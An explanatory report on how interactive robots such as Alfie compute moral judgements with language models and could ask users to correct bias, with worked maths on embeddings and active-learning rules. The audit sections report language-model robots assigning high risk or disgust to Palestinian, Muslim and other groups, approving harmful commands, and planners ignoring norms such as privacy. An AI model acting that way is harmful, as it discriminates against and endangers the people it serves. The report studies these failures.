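# How interactive robots could ask users to correct bias in their moral judgements

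## A robot that asks users to correct its moral judgements

Alfie is a talking robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany, that answers questions about right and wrong. It answers yes to "Should I kill time?" and no to "Should I kill someone?" Alfie works out its answers with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of human writing which words and sentences go together. A model that learns people's norms from their writing also learns their prejudices, so Alfie occasionally asks users whether they agree with the answer it has just given.

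That question leads to a larger idea in machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions. If a robot learns bad judgements from text, perhaps the people who talk to it can correct them in conversation, without an engineer having to find each fault first. Researchers have built parts of such a system, but no published trial seems to have tested a complete one on a robot with real users and measured whether the robot's judgements became less prejudiced.

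### How Alfie works

*Alfie* (2020), the two-page paper that introduced the robot, implements it on a Furhat, a commercial robot head with an animated face on a mask, a voice and a moving neck. In an undated customer story, *Providing moral guidance with a robot*, the manufacturer, Furhat Robotics, says the head suits this research because of its focus on conversation, its changeable appearance and its ability to display emotions.

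The user speaks to Alfie in questions that take one of a few set forms, such as "Should I ..." or "Is it okay to ...", completed by an action. The software gives the action a moral score from -1 to 1, which expresses how acceptable the action is, by measuring where the question lies among other sentences the model can represent. Alfie answers no if the score is below -0.1, yes if it is above 0.1, and gives a neutral reply if it is in between.

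The software picks the emotion on the robot's face by how similar the emotion is to the question, but moves the head according to the answer. A question about murder should therefore produce an expression that suits murder, whatever the score.

Alfie occasionally asks whether the user agrees with what it has just said. A percentage in the dialogue script sets how often it asks. A user who disagrees can offer a different answer, which the robot stores. Users who want to give many corrections at once can use a training mode, in which Alfie asks one question after another.

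*Alfie* proposes using the stored disagreements to retrain the model, but it reports no retraining, so there are no before-and-after results to compare. It also reports no user study, which is reasonable for a two-page paper about a demonstration. The abstract says Alfie "can learn" from the interaction, but although the design allows for this, nobody had yet measured it.

### Alfie in the museum

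In 2021 the city museum of Worms showed the robot, Alfie, in an exhibition marking 500 years since Martin Luther refused to take back his writings before the Imperial Diet in that city. Landesausstellung Worms 2021's *Angebote für Kinder & Jugendliche* (2021), a brochure for young visitors, gives the exhibition's title as *Hier stehe ich. Gewissen und Protest* ("Here I stand. Conscience and protest") and its dates as 3 July to 30 December. The exhibits led from Luther to later people who had suffered for following their conscience, among them Sophie Scholl, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King. According to Furhat Robotics, Alfie stood at the end of this timeline and represented the present and possible future of moral decision-making. Visitors asked it questions and received a moral score in reply. The company adds that the robot could learn from visitors who disagreed.

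The museum was open six days a week for half a year, which gave a small research project a very good chance to collect disagreements from strangers. Unfortunately, little is known about the results. The manufacturer's account omits the number of visitors, the number of disagreements and whether the model ever changed. No later evaluation of the robot seems to have been published, although the Darmstadt group may hold unpublished data. The museum stay is evidence that Alfie could hold a conversation with the public, or at least that two institutions were willing to let it try, but it wasn't a field trial of user correction.

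Landesausstellung Worms 2021's *Das mutige Herz* (2021), a flyer for a three-day holiday course in October, invites children aged eight to twelve to explore three themed areas of the exhibition, one of which is artificial intelligence. The flyer doesn't mention Alfie, but it gives some idea of who might teach the robot. A robot that learns from museum visitors will learn partly from children, and some of them will try to make it say something terrible, as users did in 2016 when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

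### Where the proposal came from

With Alfie, researchers in Darmstadt implemented on a robot a suggestion that several of them had made briefly a little earlier. The suggestion seems to have first appeared in December 2019, in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, where Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) described the algorithm that Alfie would later run on. BERT is a language model from Google. The researchers used a version of it that turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They found that one direction through this space of numbers runs roughly from actions such as "murder" and "torture" to actions such as "welcome" and "smile".

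The finding mattered for correcting moral bias because other researchers had already located a direction in word embeddings that captured gender stereotypes, and had edited the embeddings to reduce them. If morality also has a direction, someone might edit that too. Schramowski and colleagues planned to modify the embedding with human values gathered in a user study. They thought it would be "even more interesting" to have users "teach and revise the robot's moral bias", and wrote that their moral direction laid the foundation for this. Their introduction had asked whether people could contest an AI system whose ethical judgements went wrong, and correcting the robot could be one way to do so.

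The better-known statement of the idea appeared in May 2020 in *The Moral Choice Machine*, where Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) gave a full account of their method for reading moral scores out of text. Among possible next steps, their conclusion listed removing gender stereotypes from an embedding, such as the link between "nurse" and "female", while keeping norms such as the one against killing people. It also returned to the robot, whose users would teach it and revise its "moral bias" in "an interactive learning setting".

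This sentence is easy to misread because both papers use "moral bias" as the name for the score itself. "Kill people", for example, has a negative moral bias, which nobody wants to correct. Revising the robot's moral bias therefore means changing the score it gives an action, for whatever reason the user has. The researchers' own reasons had little to do with prejudice. Their 2020 model scored eating animal products at -0.061 and killing people at -0.047, so it rated eating animal products as worse than killing people. They suggested that training on moral scores from human labellers might help. Users who disagree with a robot are one possible source of such labels.

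Quadrianto, Schuller and Lattimore (2021) summarised the suggestion as putting the method into robots "enabled with active learning to have users correct potential biases". Their summary appears in *Ethical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial for the collection of articles that included the 2020 paper.

The editorial's idea is sharper than the original in two ways. The original proposes "interactive learning", which requires only that people and the robot teach and learn through some kind of exchange, while the editorial's active learning requires the machine to choose its own lessons. The editorial also replaces "moral bias", which is a score, with "potential biases", which most readers will take to mean prejudices. Its version is arguably the better project, but it is also more demanding, because a user who revises a score may remove a prejudice or add one. For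 example, someone who thinks women make bad plumbers could revise the robot's score to match that belief.

### What the words mean

From here on, bias means a systematic error or an unfair pattern in a model's judgements, not the score itself. A single silly answer, like the one about animal products, is an error but not necessarily a bias. A better candidate appears in the scores that Schramowski and colleagues published in 2019. Their BERT-based model puts "marry my boyfriend" about 0.65 on the acceptable side of zero and "marry my girlfriend" about 0.50 on the unacceptable side, though only the sex of the partner differs. One pair doesn't establish a pattern, and both numbers are small on a scale where "welcome" reaches 7.9, but if the same gap turned up in other phrases about couples, it would be a bias. The researchers themselves found it odd that the model rated travel to Germany negatively,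 as it did travel to North Korea, but rated travel to the United States positively. They suspected that historical material in Wikipedia was the cause.

A query is one question that the robot asks a person to learn from the answer, such as Alfie asking whether the user agrees. A correction is an answer that contradicts the robot's judgement and that the user intends as a reason to change it. A correction is one person's view and may be wrong, so the system still needs a way to handle it.

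Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which cases a person should label, so as to save the person's effort. Suppose a robot holds a thousand moral judgements and fifty of them are wrong. If it chooses its queries at random, about one in twenty will concern a wrong judgement, so a user who answers twenty queries will correct one error on average. If a better rule for choosing queries found a wrong judgement one time in four, the same twenty answers would correct about five. These figures are invented, and experiments would have to show whether any rule does this well on moral questions. Choosing queries well matters more on a robot than it might elsewhere, because people will label thousands of examples for pay, but very few will stand in front of a robot for that long.

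Alfie's random asking doesn't meet this definition. A percentage in the script determines when the robot asks, and it asks about whatever the user brought up. If a visitor asks about killing someone, the robot may ask for feedback on that answer, although the model's uncertainty there is probably low and it will learn almost nothing from the reply. The two marriages come up only if a visitor asks about them. In training mode, the robot supplies the questions instead. This would become active learning if the robot chose its next questions based on the model's current state, such as its uncertainty about each answer.

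### The loop in five steps

Put together, the proposal is a loop. The marriage example can go round it once.

1. The robot judges. It computes a moral score for each of a set of actions, with "marry my boyfriend" and "marry my girlfriend" among them.
2. It chooses a query. A selection rule goes through these judgements and picks one to ask about, or finds that none of them is worth an interruption. Suppose it picks "marry my girlfriend".
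3. It asks. The user hears the question and replies, and the robot records the reply, which may be a yes or a no but may also be "it depends" or a change of subject.
4. The system updates. It changes something so that the reply counts in future. That could be the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, or it could be a store of past corrections that the robot searches before it answers.
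5. The robot judges again. It scores the same actions afresh, along with others that nobody asked about.

According to the published account, Alfie makes moral judgements and asks users to correct them. It picks its queries at random and stores the replies for a later update. Nobody has reported that update, so there has been no second round of judging.

Alfie's neutral band can also hide bias from users. The 2019 scores reach almost 8 in magnitude and Alfie's scale stops at 1, so the robot would have to shrink the scores to use them. If it divided them all by the largest, "marry my boyfriend" and "marry my girlfriend" would both end up closer to zero than 0.1, and the robot would give a neutral reply to each. A user who asked about both would hear no difference between them and have nothing in particular to disagree with, but the scores would still differ, and another program that read the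 raw scores would act on that difference. Asking "do you agree with my answer?" can only reveal faults that affect the answer. To catch this one, the robot would have to compare the two scores itself and ask about the difference.

The second judgement is the easiest step to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether a correction had any effect. Suppose the user says that marrying one's girlfriend is fine. The score for that phrase should rise, but a plain list of exceptions could achieve that. A better test is whether correcting the answer to "Should I marry my girlfriend?" also changes the answer to "Is it okay to marry my girlfriend?". Schramowski and colleagues observed that the form of the question can by itself change the answer, so they averaged each score over ten forms. The robot should also judge related actions again, such as divorcing a wife or a husband, to see whether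 the same unfairness has shrunk. It should also recheck judgements that the correction should not have changed. The 2020 paper set the same condition for its plan to edit the embedding, which was meant to remove the link between "nurse" and "female" but keep the norm against killing people.

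## How a robot computes a moral judgement and how bias enters it

The robot computes a moral judgement in the first step of the loop, and every later step works on that judgement. The Moral Choice Machine is the easiest example to follow because its whole method is one subtraction, repeated for ten questions and averaged. Alfie runs on its BERT-based successor, and newer robots rely on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

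### Sentences as numbers

The Moral Choice Machine gets its embeddings from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the encoder was trained on text from forums, question-answering sites, news pages and Wikipedia.

Each list works like the coordinates of an arrow. Two numbers fix an arrow on a sheet of paper, and 512 numbers fix one in a 512-dimensional space, where the same geometry holds. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the total by the two arrows' lengths multiplied together.

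The researchers expected an appropriate answer to lie closer to its question than an inappropriate one. They based this on an assumption about how people write. If people who write about murder mostly condemn it, then "Should I murder people?" should lie closer to "No, you should not" than to "Yes, you should".

### One action worked through

For a single question, the moral score is:

score = cos(yes-answer, question) - cos(no-answer, question)

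Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the embedding of the question "Should I kill people?" was (3, 4), that of "Yes, you should" was (4, 3) and that of "No, you should not" was (5, 12). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The arrows have lengths 5, 5 and 13. The similarity of the yes-answer to the question is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5), or 0.960. The similarity of the no-answer is (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13), or 0.969. The score is 0.960 - 0.969 = -0.009, and the minus sign means the question is closer to "no".

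The real method does this with 512 numbers, then repeats it for nine more questions, including "Is it allowed to kill people?", "Is it polite to kill people?" and "Is it exemplary to kill people?". The action's moral score is the average of the ten results, which is -0.047 for "kill people" and 0.009 for "kill time".

The ten questions differ in meaning. For example, killing time is allowed but hardly exemplary. The average therefore mixes law, manners and morals, and a user who objects to the result may disagree with only one of them.

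### What the scores pick up

To check the scores, the researchers compared them with the Word Embedding Association Test, a simpler measure for single words that Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. The test subtracts a word's average similarity to a set of unpleasant words, such as "murder" and "filth", from its average similarity to a set of pleasant ones, such as "gift" and "honest". The researchers used it to find the 50 verbs with the most positive associations and the 50 with the most negative, then scored all 100 with the Moral Choice Machine. The two measures had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

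The correlation is strong, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers left out the ordinary verbs in the middle of the scale, which tends to raise a correlation. Both measures also come from text, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would accept the judgements. The moral score probably also measures in part how unpleasant a word sounds, since the negative verbs include "suppurate" and "rot", which are unpleasant but not wrong.

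The same subtraction finds gender stereotypes if the two answers are "Yes, she was" and "Yes, he was". The researchers put occupations into questions such as "Was the plumber here today?", so that a positive score meant an occupation lay closer to the female answer. "Nurse" scored 0.724 and "receptionist" 0.817, while "plumber" scored -0.575 and "president" -0.576. "Waitress" had the highest score, at 0.840, but the word means a woman, so that result is just good English. The other four words leave the person's sex open. (These numbers are much larger than the moral scores, but they come from different questions and answers, so the sizes aren't comparable.)

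The training that puts "murder" near "no" in the encoder also puts "nurse" near "she", without anyone programming in either association, because both are common in what people write. The calculation does not separate norms worth keeping from stereotypes worth removing, so people have to make that distinction.

### Where the scores go wrong

For a single verb, the rankings are often sensible. Killing time scores highest, followed by killing a killer, killing mosquitoes, killing in general and killing people. Comparisons between different verbs are much worse, as some of the scores that Schramowski and colleagues published show:

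| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 |
| Kill time | 0.009 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Have a gun to kill people | -0.039 |
| Go to church | -0.040 |
| Marry a woman | -0.046 |
| Be vegetarian | -0.046 |
| Kill people | -0.047 |
| Marry a man | -0.047 |
| Eat meat | -0.049 |
| Trust a machine | -0.058 |
| Harm people | -0.058 |
| Eat animal products | -0.061 |

Killing people gets the same score as marrying a man, and both eating meat and being vegetarian get negative scores. The score for torturing prisoners is close to zero, and the researchers describe it as rather neutral. But in their test of 100 verbs, the line between good and bad actions lay at about -0.02, which puts torturing prisoners on the good side by some margin. They concede that the method's ranking of very different actions is questionable.

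Adding kind words to a harmful action can also raise its score. "Harm people" scores -0.058, "harm good people" -0.035, and "harm good, nice and friendly people" -0.021. With seven adjectives (good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny), the score rises to 0.019, which rates harming these people as more acceptable than killing time. The researchers tested individual actions with a version of the encoder that first averages the embeddings of a sentence's words, so seven kind adjectives can probably outweigh one cruel verb. Users could cause this error by accident, since people often describe each other with adjectives.

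### Prejudice, slant and plain error

A user might want to correct any of these answers, but the right correction depends on what has gone wrong.

Social prejudice is an unjustified difference in how a model treats groups of people, such as the link between plumbers and men. Detecting it usually requires comparing scores for similar phrases. The 2020 model gives low scores to "marry a man" (-0.047), "marry a woman" (-0.046) and "marry somebody" (-0.039). These scores are unreasonable, but they are too similar to suggest prejudice against gay men. The BERT-based model, by contrast, scored marrying a boyfriend and marrying a girlfriend differently. To correct a prejudice, a system has to change how the model treats a group across many phrases, including ones the user never mentioned.

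A plain error is a judgement that hardly anyone holds, such as approving of harm to people because they are sweet and funny. Almost any user could correct it, and the correction could apply everywhere. But there may be many such errors with little in common, so correcting one may not help with the others.

Cultural or historical bias is harder to correct, because the judgement may be right for some people. A model trained mostly on writing from one country or century will tend to reproduce the norms of that place or time. Two users who correct it in opposite directions may both be describing their own communities accurately. Each correction might therefore need to apply only within that user's community, and the robot would need to identify whom it is serving.

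Schramowski and colleagues looked for such slants by training the encoder further on different collections of text. They used Reuters news from three periods between 1987 and 2009, books from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and a set that combined four religious texts with the constitutions of 193 countries. They ranked the same actions by moral score in each collection. Going to church ranked 11th in the religious and constitutional texts and 27th in the news of 2008 and 2009. Becoming a good parent fell from first in the news of 1996 and 1997 to ninth in the news of 2008 and 2009, where going to work ranked second. Divorcing one's wife fell from 28th in eighteenth-century books to 123rd in nineteenth-century ones.

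Some of the changes in these rankings are probably noise rather than changes in people's morals. In the books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" is among the five most acceptable actions, a view that people don't seem to have held in any century. Some phrases never appear in the collection that produced their score. "Marry my boyfriend" scores 0.122 after training on the religious and constitutional texts, although marrying and "my boyfriend" never occur together in them. The score must come from something else, perhaps the separate words or what the encoder had learned earlier. The experiment is good evidence that the source text changes the judgements, but weaker evidence that each change reflects what people believed.

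### Discrimination by robots that run on language models

A large language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. To get a decision from one, a robot's software can describe the situation, list the options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next words. SayCan, a method from Google, combines this probability with an estimate of whether the robot can carry out the action. Comparing options this way resembles the Moral Choice Machine, which also computes how well each answer in a fixed set fits.

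*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to look for prejudice. In 2022, Hundt had led a study of a robot program that relied on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The program identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men. The 2024 study instead tested tasks that researchers had already proposed for robots around people, such as deciding how far to trust a co-worker, whom to rescue first and what facial expression to show.

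In the security task, for example, the prompt describes a patrol officer who judges people to be low, medium or high risk, and stops just before the verdict on one person. The researchers filled in that person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, one characteristic at a time, and recorded the probability of each verdict. Only the description changed, so any difference in the probabilities came from it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral.

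Mistral 7B gave the verdict "high risk" a probability of at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people, and gave its lowest risk scores to Japanese, British and European people. When it had to choose a facial expression, it picked disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people, and fear for Arab people. A robot head like Alfie's could show those expressions to people from these groups.

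GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave harmful options a probability close to zero for most people, but a high probability when it did choose one. For example, it assigned low trust in a factory task to people described as "mute" or "gypsy" with a probability above 0.7. Someone who tried a handful of descriptions could easily miss these confident errors, which are wrong judgements made with little uncertainty. The results also depended on the word used for a group: GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" person, although the two words refer to the same people. A user who corrected the answer for one word would have to check the other as well.

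The results of the rescue task are harder to judge. Both models tended to give low priority to members of socially dominant groups, such as cisgender men and able-bodied people. Azeem and colleagues regard this as mostly positive, because disasters hit marginalised groups harder, but they add that it could also show a lack of care for the people given low priority. A man waiting for rescue might well call it discrimination, so even when an audit finds a clear pattern, people may disagree about whether it is unfair.

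The study is a limited guide to today's robots because both models are old and the prompts demanded a verdict on a person from a single characteristic, with no option to decline. A newer chat model might refuse, and a sensible designer wouldn't request such a verdict. But robots can learn about a person's characteristics from conversation or cameras, and a developer might pass all of this information to the model without thinking. The study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Lindahl (2025) writes that every tested model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could result in serious harm.

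Bias can also enter before the robot makes any judgement. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which social robots' person-detection software was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A person the robot doesn't detect won't get a chance to correct it.

### Whose priorities a robot follows

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, looked for cultural slant in robots' moral judgements. They adapted dilemmas from the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, so that the choice became whom a robot should help first. A teaching robot might have to choose between five failing students and two, a companion robot between a distressed child and a distressed grandparent, and a ticket kiosk between a celebrity and an ordinary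 traveller.

The nine scenarios were split equally between care, education and public services. The researchers gave them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of prompt and ran each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

People in all four countries tend to favour the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest, the United States scores 0.68 for sparing the larger group and Japan scores 0. A model that followed these differences would favour the larger group more often in the American version of a scenario than in the Japanese one. To measure how closely the models followed them, Ng and Kasneci took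 every pair of countries, counted the pairs that a model put in the survey's order, subtracted those it reversed, and divided by the total. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relation. The score over all 864 comparisons was 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while the other three models scored between -0.051 and 0.069.

The models often gave the same answer for every country. On the choice between many and few, 40 of GPT-4o's 48 results showed no difference between countries. GPT-4o was also inconsistent about status. It mostly favoured a homeless patient over a chief executive for a rehabilitation session, but nearly always favoured a celebrity over an ordinary traveller for a new ticket. It's hard to think of a culture that would usually make both choices.

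The study's main finding is that calibration was nearly twice as good in the Western languages. About 31% of the English and Spanish results matched the survey in both order and direction, compared with about 18% of the Chinese and Japanese ones. This gap is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the English and Spanish matches came from a model that picked the same option almost every time, which counts as a match if the other countries happen to come out lower. If one counts only matches where the model's answers varied, the United States and Mexico have 14 each out of 144, Japan has 12 and China has 8. All four results are poor, and the differences between them are fairly small.

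Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes made its answers match the survey less closely. The only prompts that consistently improved the match contained examples of how people in the country tend to choose. The researchers had written these examples to agree with the survey, so the prompts already contained part of the answer. Still, a robot's owner could supply such examples without retraining the model.

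Ng and Kasneci rightly treat the survey as a descriptive baseline rather than the right answer, and they acknowledge that judgements about car crashes may not carry over to whom a robot helps first. The survey also records a preference for people of higher status in all four countries. A kiosk that rebooked the celebrity first would match that preference and still be unfair to the other traveller. Correcting a robot's bias by moving its judgements towards what most local people prefer can therefore introduce a prejudice.

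### Norms that nobody mentions

Both audits asked the model directly to make the choice. In practice, a robot will often meet a moral question unprompted, while doing another task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes. Each scene gives the robot an ordinary goal that it can reach properly or improperly, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. The instructions do not mention the norm, but the robot's view of the scene contains the evidence for it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro served as planners, the part of the system that decides what the robot does.

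The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the specific rule. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the planners didn't apply norms they were able to follow. The remaining failures more often involved a conflict between the norm and the goal, where the planner pursued one at the expense of the other.

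Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help with the planner Gemini 3 Pro, whose compliance without help was 21.6%. Retrieving five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts in the scene, without mentioning any norm, helped much more, raising it to 67.1%.

The scenes are short and synthetic, and some of the norms are debatable. No planner washed a used dish without a hint, but a robot that does what its owner asked and then stops isn't obviously behaving badly. The norm against entering private rooms is clearer, and the planners followed it in 0.7% of trials without guidance and in 71.3% once the researchers had stated the rule. These planners would probably have given a sensible answer if a user had asked whether it is okay to enter someone's private room uninvited, and the user would have found nothing to correct.

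## Choosing which judgements to ask about

The selection rule determines which judgements the robot asks users about, and therefore which errors they can correct. Most rules favour judgements in which the model has low confidence. This saves a lot of effort if the errors are among those judgements. But a model can also be highly confident in a prejudiced judgement, and a robot that follows these rules will rarely ask about it.

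### Random questioning

The simplest rule is to pick a judgement at random and ask the user about it. Most of these queries are wasted on judgements that were already right. The advantage is that every judgement is equally likely to be chosen, whatever confidence the model assigns it.

Any rule also needs a supply of possible questions. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes learners that pick from a fixed pool of cases, learners that meet cases one at a time in a stream, and learners that compose their own. Alfie's training mode could use a pool. In ordinary conversation, users bring up actions one at a time, so the robot can only decide whether to ask about each one. A small change would turn this into active learning. Alfie could ask whenever a score was close to its dividing line, instead of asking a fixed percentage of the time. A robot with a correction memory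 could also ask when it found no stored case like the new one.

Composing new questions is riskier than choosing from an existing set. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a program composed images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images contained no recognisable character. A robot that combined verbs and objects freely would soon ask meaningless questions, such as whether it is okay to divorce bread.

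### Uncertainty sampling

Under uncertainty sampling, the robot asks about the model's least certain judgement. If the model gives each action a probability of being acceptable, the robot asks about the action whose probability is closest to 0.5.

Settles illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial points in two overlapping groups. A model that learned from 30 randomly chosen labels classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, while one that learned from 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling classified 90% correctly. Most of the randomly chosen points lay far from the line between the groups, so their labels were of little use in locating it. The gain was smaller when the task was to tell real messages about baseball from ones about hockey. After 30 labels, accuracy was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random questioning. Unlike those messages, though, many moral questions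 have no correct label.

The Moral Choice Machine produces scores rather than probabilities, but a score's distance from the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable actions can stand in for certainty. The robot would ask first about the actions with scores closest to the cutoff. Schramowski and colleagues did not apply a selection rule to their scores, so the distances in this table were calculated for this report from their published numbers.

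| Action | Moral score | Distance from a cut at 0 | Distance from a cut at -0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to school | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Have a gun to kill people | -0.039 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| Marry a man | -0.047 | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| Kill people | -0.047 | 0.047 | 0.027 |

With the cutoff at 0, the robot would ask about torturing prisoners but not about marrying a man. It is right to ask about torture, which the model narrowly approves of, but the model's judgement on marriage is also wrong, and the user would not learn of it.

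The researchers found the line between good and bad single verbs at around -0.02. With the cut there, torturing prisoners and marrying a man are almost equally near it. They would tie exactly at -0.022, so "around -0.02" is too rough to settle which of the two comes first. The first of the five questions would now be about having a gun to kill people, where the model's answer was already right. The order of the questions depends heavily on the cut, which nobody has measured well, and it's also unclear whether a cut for single verbs suits whole phrases.

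A more basic problem with using these distances is that a score near the cut can mean either that the model has conflicting evidence or that the action has little moral importance. Going to school is probably near the cut for the second reason, and a user who had to answer questions about it might reasonably doubt that the robot was useful.

Uncertainty sampling can still find some prejudices. The BERT-based model gives marrying a boyfriend and marrying a girlfriend slightly different scores, but both are close to zero, so the robot would probably ask about both fairly soon.

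### Asking near a boundary that moves

In the example above, a designer sets the cut. A support vector machine instead learns the boundary between two classes from labelled examples, and places it where the gap to the nearest examples on each side is widest. To choose a question, the robot fits the boundary to the answers it has so far and asks about the unlabelled action nearest to that boundary. It then refits the boundary with the new answer included.

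Suppose the robot could place every action on a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 100, and that a user has accepted an action at 20 and rejected one at 80. The robot estimates the user's boundary at the midpoint, 50, and asks about an action near there. If the user accepts it, the estimate moves to 65, halfway between 50 and 80. Each answer halves the range in which the user's true boundary could lie, from 60 points to 30, then 15, and to less than one point after six answers. If the robot instead chose actions at random, two in five of its first questions would be about actions below 20 or above 80, where the answer is already clear, and the share of wasted questions would grow as the range shrank.

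Moral judgements don't lie on a single scale. In an embedding with hundreds of numbers per sentence, a boundary can tilt in many directions, so each answer rules out a smaller share of the possible boundaries. The example also assumes that the robot has put every action in the right place. If it had put marrying a man at 95, far from the boundary, it would never ask about that action.

### Bayesian active learning by disagreement

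Both rules work poorly on questions that divide people. Suppose half of all users say that eating meat is fine and half say it isn't. A model that has learned this will give a 0.5 probability that a user says it's fine. This makes eating meat look like the best thing to ask about, even though one more answer would teach the model almost nothing.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule that avoids this, called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). The learner keeps several models that are plausible given the answers so far, and asks the question on which their predictions differ most. If every model predicts that users will split evenly over meat, the models agree and there is no reason to ask.

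BALD measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no question where a model gives "yes" the probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, as with a fair coin. It falls to 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and to 0 when the model is certain. The value of a query is then:

information gain = H(average prediction) - average H(prediction)

The first term is the uncertainty of the candidates taken together, and the second is the uncertainty that each has on its own. Two equally likely candidates are enough to show how it works:

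| Predictions of the two candidates | H(average prediction) | Average H(prediction) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling on the average prediction would treat predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 the same as 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs average 0.5. BALD gives the first pair the highest value in the table and the second pair a value of zero.

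The 0.53 bits are the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about which candidate is right. Before the user answers, each candidate has a probability of 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the user says yes, the probability that the candidate that predicted "yes" at 0.9 is right rises to 0.9; if the user says no, the other candidate's probability rises to 0.9 instead. Either answer reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

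To compute every gain in this longer way, the robot would have to update its candidates for each possible answer to each possible question. For a thousand yes-or-no questions, that is two thousand updates before it asks anything. The formula gives the same result from the candidates' current predictions, so the robot needs to update the candidates only after the user actually answers. The idea of choosing questions by information gain dates back to the 1950s, so this saving was a large part of what Houlsby and colleagues contributed.

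Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other rules, including random questioning, uncertainty sampling and the boundary rule for support vector machines. The tests used three artificial datasets, eight standard ones on subjects such as wine and cancer, and three sets of pairwise preferences. BALD clearly beat random questioning and was the best or among the best on every dataset. On average, the other rules needed more labels than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance achieved with all the labels. Uncertainty sampling did badly where a block of points with unreliable labels lay on the boundary, and the boundary rule did well on some datasets and very badly on others. BALD sometimes started poorly too, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing the first few queries at random.

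None of this data concerned morals. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested the boundary rule and BALD on simulated moral preferences in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Both methods did better than random questions only under some conditions.

Even an informative question can be about an unusual judgement. "Steal time" scores 0.003 in the Moral Choice Machine, so uncertainty sampling would pick it early, but few other judgements resemble it and the answer would improve little else. Settles describes a fix that multiplies a query's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other cases in the pool. A robot that uses sentence embeddings can already compute these similarities. However, phrases about small minorities may also be unlike most of the pool, so the fix could lead the robot to ask less about the people against whom the model is most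 biased.

### Choosing comparisons

Robotics researchers use similar rules to learn how people want a robot to move. The robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. It uses the answers to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores any movement. The simplest version multiplies each feature, such as speed or distance from people, by a weight and adds the results. The robot then has to find only the weights.

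In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues chose these comparisons by volume removal, in which the robot picks the pair whose answer will rule out as many possible weights as it can, whichever movement the user prefers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares this with a rule based on information gain, which weighs what the robot would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to answer confidently. BALD's second term also accounts for this ability. It is large when even a person whose weights were known would find the choice hard, so hard pairs get a low value. The paper also gives a condition for when the robot should stop asking. A talking robot needs one too, or it will keep interrupting the user for tiny gains.

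Comparisons could reveal moral errors that yes-or-no questions can't. The Moral Choice Machine rates eating animal products as worse than killing people, but gives both negative scores. A user who opposes both would agree that each is wrong and have nothing to correct. Asking which of the two is worse would reveal the error to the user.

People also find comparisons easier than ratings, according to *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for this kind of learning. But each comparison carries very little information, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, and identifying the right ordering of a thousand actions takes about 8,500 bits, which would require more questions than any user will answer.

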